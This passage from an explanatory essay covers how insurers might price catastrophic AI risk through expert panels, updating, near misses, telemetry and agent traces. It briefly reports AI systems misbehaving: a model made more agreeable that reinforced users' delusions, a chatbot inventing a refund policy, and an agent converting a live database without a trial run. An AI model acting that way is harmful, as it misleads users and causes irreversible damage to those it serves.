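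A customer who asks several insurers for a quote will usually take the lowest. In the next table, five insurers each believe one of the panel's experts and quote a price, before expenses, for the same $500 million limit.

| Chance of a claim that the insurer believes | Quote with a load of 0.2 | Quote with the full limit set aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $80.0 million | $84.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | $14.9 million | $43.4 million |
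| 1 in 1,000 | $3.7 million | $39.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.05 million | $38.9 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.32 million | $38.8 million |

With a load of 0.2, the most optimistic insurer wins with a bid of $320,000, about a thirty-fifth of the linear pool's expected loss. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the lowest bidder tends to be the one who has underestimated the cost most. Adding bidders makes the problem worse, since the lowest of 20 estimates will usually be lower than the lowest of five. Hogarth and Kunreuther cite work by Jeryl Mumpower showing that insurers who understand the winner's curse have reason to add a surcharge when the probability is uncertain, which may explain some of the high prices in the surveys.

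Trout describes other reasons insurers may charge too little. Insurers entering a new market may accept low prices to win customers and collect claims data before their rivals do. That can work for small, frequent claims, but an underwriter who sets too low a price for catastrophe risk may have left by the time a catastrophe reveals the mistake.

Capital rules limit this better than asking insurers to agree on a probability. If every insurer had to set aside the full limit, the lowest quote would rise to $38.8 million and the highest would be only about twice that. But cover would then be expensive even if the optimists were right, and fewer customers would buy it. Trout suggests a less strict requirement, that any insurer providing compulsory cover have a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best.

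Insurers can also lower the price by excluding whatever the experts disagree about most. If nine tenths of the 1-in-10 expert's estimate came from attacks on power grids and similar infrastructure, excluding such attacks would cut the linear pool from 2.22% to 0.42% and the premium from $25.9 million to $8.6 million. The policy would still have a $500 million limit, but it would no longer cover the disaster the expert fears. Trout thinks insurers would almost certainly exclude infrastructure failures and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms if the law let them. A buyer should therefore compare exclusions before prices.

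### Who should carry the uncertainty

Trout proposes a law that would require each of the few companies building the most advanced models to buy at least about $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes, which the policies could not exclude. Companies could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. With a captive, the developer would still bear all the risk, and the only estimate of its probability would be the developer's own.

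Private insurers would probably not offer that much cover, so Trout suggests that the developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A mutual returns surplus money to its members, which makes a high price easier to accept when nobody knows the right one. It could charge the linear pool's 5.2%, or about $103 million a year for each $2 billion limit, and pay back much of that over time if the optimists proved right. Its members could also lend it engineers who understand the technology.

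A mutual does not make the risk smaller. With five members it would collect about $517 million a year, so one full-limit claim would use up nearly four years of premiums. Kunreuther and colleagues warn that mutuals are hard to form because each company tends to think it is the safest and does not want to pay for the others, and competing AI developers may well feel the same way. If they refused to form one, Trout would have the government force insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, which would charge more than a mutual and probably invest less in preventing losses.

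Making only the developer liable could also make better use of scarce capital. If victims can sue the developer, the cloud provider and the company that used the model, three insurers may each hold capital against the same disaster. With one liable party, only one insurer would. The Price-Anderson Act did something similar for nuclear plants. However, making only the developer liable would also remove other companies' reason to be careful.

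Kunreuther and colleagues favor dividing losses into three layers. The customer pays the first, private insurers or a mutual pay the next, and the government pays everything above a fixed amount. Because the government's promise caps insurers' losses, they can hold less capital. Woo, who worked for the modeling company RMS, told Congress in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005) that doubts about the estimates made terrorism insurers hesitant to commit money and that government support steadied them.

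A government layer shifts the consequences of the disagreement to taxpayers without settling it. Suppose the government covers $9 billion of losses above the first $1 billion, and the panel's estimates apply to a disaster large enough to use all of that cover. The expected cost is $200 million a year with the linear pool and $9 million with the geometric pool. If the government charged the lower amount, it might be subsidizing AI developers by about $190 million a year. If it charged nothing in advance, as in the American terrorism program, it would not have to choose a number, but developers would have less reason to reduce the risk.

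In the United States, state funds for leaking underground storage tanks charged about a tenth of what commercial insurers would have charged for similar risks, according to an estimate that Kunreuther and colleagues cite. Tank owners then had little reason to buy private cover, unless they feared that the fund would run out of money. Some of the gap may have been the private insurers' surcharge for uncertainty, so it does not prove that the funds charged too little. But once a cheap public fund exists, private insurers sell few policies, and the market produces little evidence about the right price.

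## Revising the price as evidence arrives

An insurer that sets its first price from a panel's judgment can revise it each year. The linear pool makes this easy because it treats each expert's estimate as a hypothesis. In the five-expert panel, the estimates ran from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, and each started with a weight of 20%. After each year, the insurer uses Raiffa's rule to shift weight toward the experts who gave a higher probability to what happened.

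### Updating the five estimates

The expert who puts the annual probability of a loss at 1 in 10 implies a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of ten years without one. The 1-in-100 expert's estimate implies a 90% chance, and the other three imply at least 99%. Ten years without a loss therefore reduce the weight on the 1-in-10 estimate, and the pooled annual probability falls from 2.22% to 1.06%. The table also shows the premium for a $500 million limit, with a load of 0.2 and no expenses.

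| What has happened | Weight of the 1-in-10 expert | Pooled chance of a loss next year | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 2.22% | $25.9 million |
| 4 years without a loss | 14% | 1.65% | $21.0 million |
| 10 years without a loss | 8% | 1.06% | $15.6 million |
| 30 years without a loss | 1% | 0.34% | $7.5 million |
| A loss in the first year | 90% | 9.1% | $74.2 million |
| 10 years without a loss, then a loss | 77% | 7.9% | $66.8 million |

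Ten years without a loss cut the premium by 40%, while one loss in the first year nearly triples it. A year without a loss is weak evidence because all the experts expected it. The most worried expert put its chance at 90% and the least worried at almost 100%. Their probabilities for a loss differ by a factor of 10,000, so a loss is much stronger evidence. Years without a loss do little to separate the four experts other than the most worried. After ten such years, the 1-in-100 expert has lost only about a tenth of their weight relative to the 1-in-100,000 expert.

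The insurer can learn much from a loss only if it has kept the high estimate. If performance weights had removed the expert who estimated 1 in 10, a loss in the first year would raise the pooled probability only to 0.9%, because no evidence can raise a weight of zero. An insurer that treated the geometric pool's 0.1% as certain would still price the risk at 0.1% after the loss. In case the whole panel is too optimistic, the insurer could give a small weight to a higher probability than any expert proposed.

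The insurer could instead call the panel back after a few years and ask for new estimates. The experts will already have taken the quiet years into account, so the insurer should not also adjust their weights for those years.

### When the insured systems keep changing

These figures assume that the true probability stays the same from year to year. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. At that pace, that length grows about eightfold during a one-year policy.

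Giving older years less weight is a simple way to allow for change. If each year counts half as much as the one after it, even an endless run of years without a loss counts as only two (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and the pooled probability never falls below about 1.92%. A loss also becomes weaker evidence with time, especially if the developer has fixed the fault that caused it. Someone still has to judge how quickly experience goes out of date and whether the fix worked.

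Growing use has a similar effect. Trout and colleagues estimate that use of the leading AI models grew by about 350% a year, or 4.5-fold, from 2023 to 2025. If the chance of a disaster rises in proportion to use, a 1-in-100 chance this year becomes about 1 in 23 next year. By comparison, a year without a disaster lowers the panel's estimate by only about 7%.

### Credibility weighting

Actuaries have a standard shortcut for blending a prior estimate with an insurer's own experience, which they call credibility weighting:

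new estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × prior estimate

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of years of experience, and Z is the weight on that experience in the estimate. The constant k is the variance due to luck divided by the variance between the possible true rates. For the five experts, these variances are 0.0202 and 0.00153, so k is about 13. After ten quiet years, Z is 43% and the new estimate is 0.57 × 2.22%, or 1.27%, a little above the exact answer of 1.06%. After one year with a loss, Z is 7% and the estimate is 9.1%, the same as the exact answer.

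The more closely the experts agree, the less the insurer's experience changes the estimate. If they had answered between 1 in 30 and 1 in 300, as in the earlier example of a panel in closer agreement, k would be about 113. Ten years without a loss would then lower the estimate only from 1.43% to 1.32%.

For losses that strike customers separately, n counts policies as well as years. An insurer with 1,000 such customers would give its claims data a weight, Z, of about 99% after one year, leaving almost none for the panel's opinion. For a fault that strikes every customer together, n would still be 1 after that year. Claims data could therefore soon replace expert judgment in pricing ordinary AI losses, while the price for catastrophes would always depend partly on the panel.

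### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so an insurer can learn from them faster. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence of events at Three Mile Island melted part of the core.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979 to learn from such events. For each serious fault that plants report, analysts use a model of the plant to calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's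 steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The commission put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

Adding up these chances gives a rough accident rate even when no accidents have occurred. Suppose 100 reactors have eleven precursors in a year, ten with a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage and one with a 1-in-100 chance. The total is 0.011 expected accidents that year, or about 1 in 9,000 per reactor. The worst event accounts for 91% of that total, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the analysts judged it.

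An AI near miss could be any event in which most of the steps toward an insured loss happened but the last did not. Trout and colleagues describe two candidates. In the first, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable in 2025, then withdrew the change about a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions. In the second, security researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every AI agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product.

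The next table shows how much such data could add, assuming that one near miss in 50 becomes a full-limit loss. The 1-in-10 expert should then expect five near misses a year, the 1-in-100 expert one every two years, and the others far fewer.

| First year's record | Pooled chance of a loss next year |
|---|---|
| No loss, near misses not counted | 2.07% |
| No loss and no near misses | 0.22% |
| No loss and two near misses | 5.7% |

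If one near miss in 50 becomes a loss, one year without near misses would lower the estimate further than 30 years without a loss. But that figure is itself a judgment. If it were one in five, a year without near misses would lower the estimate only to 1.6%. Nuclear engineers can calculate much of the chance that a near miss becomes a loss from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI has no such records, so a panel would have to estimate that chance for each near miss. This question is narrower than the yearly chance of a catastrophe because most of the chain of events has already happened, so the experts' answers may differ less.

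The reports would also have to be complete. If developers kept near misses to themselves, the insurer would receive no reports and cut its premium by more than three quarters. AI agents can also fail unnoticed by continuing to produce plausible but wrong results. Trout and colleagues recommend an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation, but they doubt that developers would volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputations, so they want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. The European Union's AI Act already requires some reports, but much of that information will go only to regulators. An insurer would also need to know how much customers use each system, since ten near misses in a million tasks is a much higher rate than ten in a billion.

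### What the first records cover

Existing AI records were not designed for revising insurance prices. RAND's 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits mostly concern deepfakes, misinformation and copyright. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports that companies that merely use AI, which would buy most of the policies, barely appear in that data. Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, had reached entry 1697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a California police officer who reportedly used a license-plate tracking system to follow a woman he was seeing, and an insurer can't learn from it how often AI models fail.

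Insurers' own claims data are also hard to interpret. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it is not among the top 20 causes in the insurer Allianz's claims data. Allianz explains that insurers record many AI losses as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims, often because nobody documented the role of AI. The cyber insurer Coalition has clearer data for its part of the market. Its *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026) uses claims from more than 110,000 policyholders to show where AI has driven up cyber claims and where it has not. A sample that large is useful for pricing ordinary attacks, but it adds little for an attack that hits every policyholder at once.

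Trout and colleagues compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year but use grew faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They warn that the data are noisy and mix very different kinds of events. They also think the worst losses are getting larger. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and in 2025 a solar company sued Google over false AI-generated statements that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. An insurer that looked only at the incident rate would lower its price while the worst losses were growing.

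An actuary could try to estimate the tail by fitting a curve to the largest known losses and extending it. Suppose the insurer has 100 losses above $1 million, and the chance that such a loss exceeds a larger amount falls as a power of that amount:

chance of exceeding x = (x / $1 million)⁻ᵃ

If losses above $1 million follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1, one in 1,000 of them will exceed $1 billion. But an exponent estimated from 100 losses has a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.2, so the share could be anywhere from 1 in 250 to 1 in 4,000. That range assumes that the power law holds for the largest losses and that they will have the same causes as the small ones. The failure of a model that many companies use would break the second assumption. Loss data are also hard to collect, because public databases rarely record what an incident cost and many lawsuits end in private settlements.

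### Prices from tests and usage data

Because claims data go out of date so quickly, Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure the insured system directly. They propose this formula:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation load / (1 − profit margin)

The insurer estimates the probability of failure from performance evaluations, which simulate the system's normal work and count its failures. It estimates severity from past incidents, including similar ones that did not involve AI, and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible. Exposure is the amount of use, ideally measured from telemetry, the records of customer activity that model providers collect automatically. The system and sector factors adjust for safeguards and the type of business. The accumulation load covers failures that hit many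 customers together.

Suppose a company's AI agent handles a million tasks a year, one in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $5,000. The expected loss is $50,000. With a system factor of 0.8 for good safeguards, a sector factor of 1.5, an accumulation load of 1.3 and a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $87,000. If the company doubled its use of the agent, the insurer would see the increase in the telemetry and could raise the price without waiting for claims.

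This method suits frequent, moderate losses, and Trout and colleagues limit it mainly to companies that build on or use the leading models. Even for these companies, it takes about 300,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 tasks. The tests must also resemble the real work, which someone has to judge.

Expert judgment has the most influence over the accumulation load, which Trout and colleagues call the most uncertain part of the formula. Suppose a fault in a shared model would cost the insurer $1 million for each customer. At a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the fault adds $100 to each customer's expected annual loss, and at 1 in 100 it adds $10,000. Testing one customer's agent cannot show which probability is right, so the insurer must again ask a panel to estimate the chance of a rare shared failure, and its members may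 disagree as widely as before.

### Loss estimates from recorded behavior

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) starts from traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did during a task. Fixed rules score each action for how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it came in the task, and how clearly a claims handler could blame the agent. An action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, scores zero. A formula converts the scores into a probability of a claim, and the customer's assets and policy terms determine the claim's cost.

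In one example, an agent has to repair some software and then convert a company's live database. Nine of its ten actions are nearly harmless, but it converts the database without a trial run. The method estimates a 22% chance of a loss, so with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450. The premium is that amount plus 5%, $50 for administration, and 0.3 times the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, for a total of about $12,300. The insurer could also have stopped the agent before the conversion and asked a person to check it, which may be the more valuable use of the method.

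In a simulated set of customers, this approach cut the average pricing error to $569 per task, from $17,700 when every customer was charged the same price. The true losses in the simulation came from the researchers' own assumptions, so the result shows only that the method works if those assumptions hold. An expert audit left 295 of 300 labels on real traces unchanged, but Xu and colleagues say the audit does not confirm the dollar amounts. They had no AI insurance claims, so they checked the scale of the losses against 31 public cases, most of them from other fields. These include a $460 million trading software error at Knight Capital in 2012 and a cyberattack on Change Healthcare that cost an estimated $2.3 billion.

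People chose the weights for the five scores, the typical losses and, at first, the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Claims could correct all three within a few years. The estimated chance of a failure that affects every customer is harder to correct. Xu and colleagues prove that selling more policies does not remove this risk, but their method needs an outside estimate of its probability, because traces of agents working separately contain no information about it. An insurer would want its premiums to cover a typical year even without outside capital or reinsurance. In their simulations, premiums did so only 24% of the time with a load of 0.3 on the worst outcomes, and 80% of the time with a load of 1. They also restrict the method to agents with a defined job and limited permissions, which excludes the open-ended systems behind most fears of catastrophe.

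### Telling safe companies from risky ones

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers will measure individual companies well. They base this on cyber insurance, where companies did not have to report most attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how customers had set up their security, and brokers and customers resisted closer inspection. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers could not easily learn from claims either, because the lawyers who oversaw investigations sometimes kept the findings out of the record. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI companies to be even harder to measure, since experts disagree about which safeguards work.

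Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk lacks data at first, and that insurers can test an AI system cheaply, unlike a nuclear plant. Cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. He adds that crude prices can still work overall, as cyber insurers' generally healthy loss ratios suggest. A premium based on size also rises as a company does more business, which gives the company some reason for restraint.

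Trout and colleagues offer evidence that skill matters. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap in loss ratios between the best five and the worst five grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. But luck alone would produce some gap, because the comparison covers only five insurers at each end and ranks them by their results. The gap would also widen in any year with heavier losses.

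The reply is persuasive for ordinary losses, where tests and claims can be used to correct each other. It is weaker for catastrophes, because the loss ratio cannot show whether the overall price is right and because Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint about flat prices fully applies. If two developers have the same revenue and one is far more careful, a price based on revenue overcharges the careful one and may drive it away.

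A panel could help here even if it cannot agree on the size of the risk. Experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 might still agree that a developer that does not monitor its models is about twice as likely to cause a disaster as one that does. Applied to the pooled 2.22%, that ratio would give the first developer a probability of about 3.0% and the second about 1.5%, with expected losses of $14.8 million and $7.4 million on a $500 million limit. The insurer could ask the panel for the ratio directly, and revise it as it learns from tests and near misses which safeguards work.
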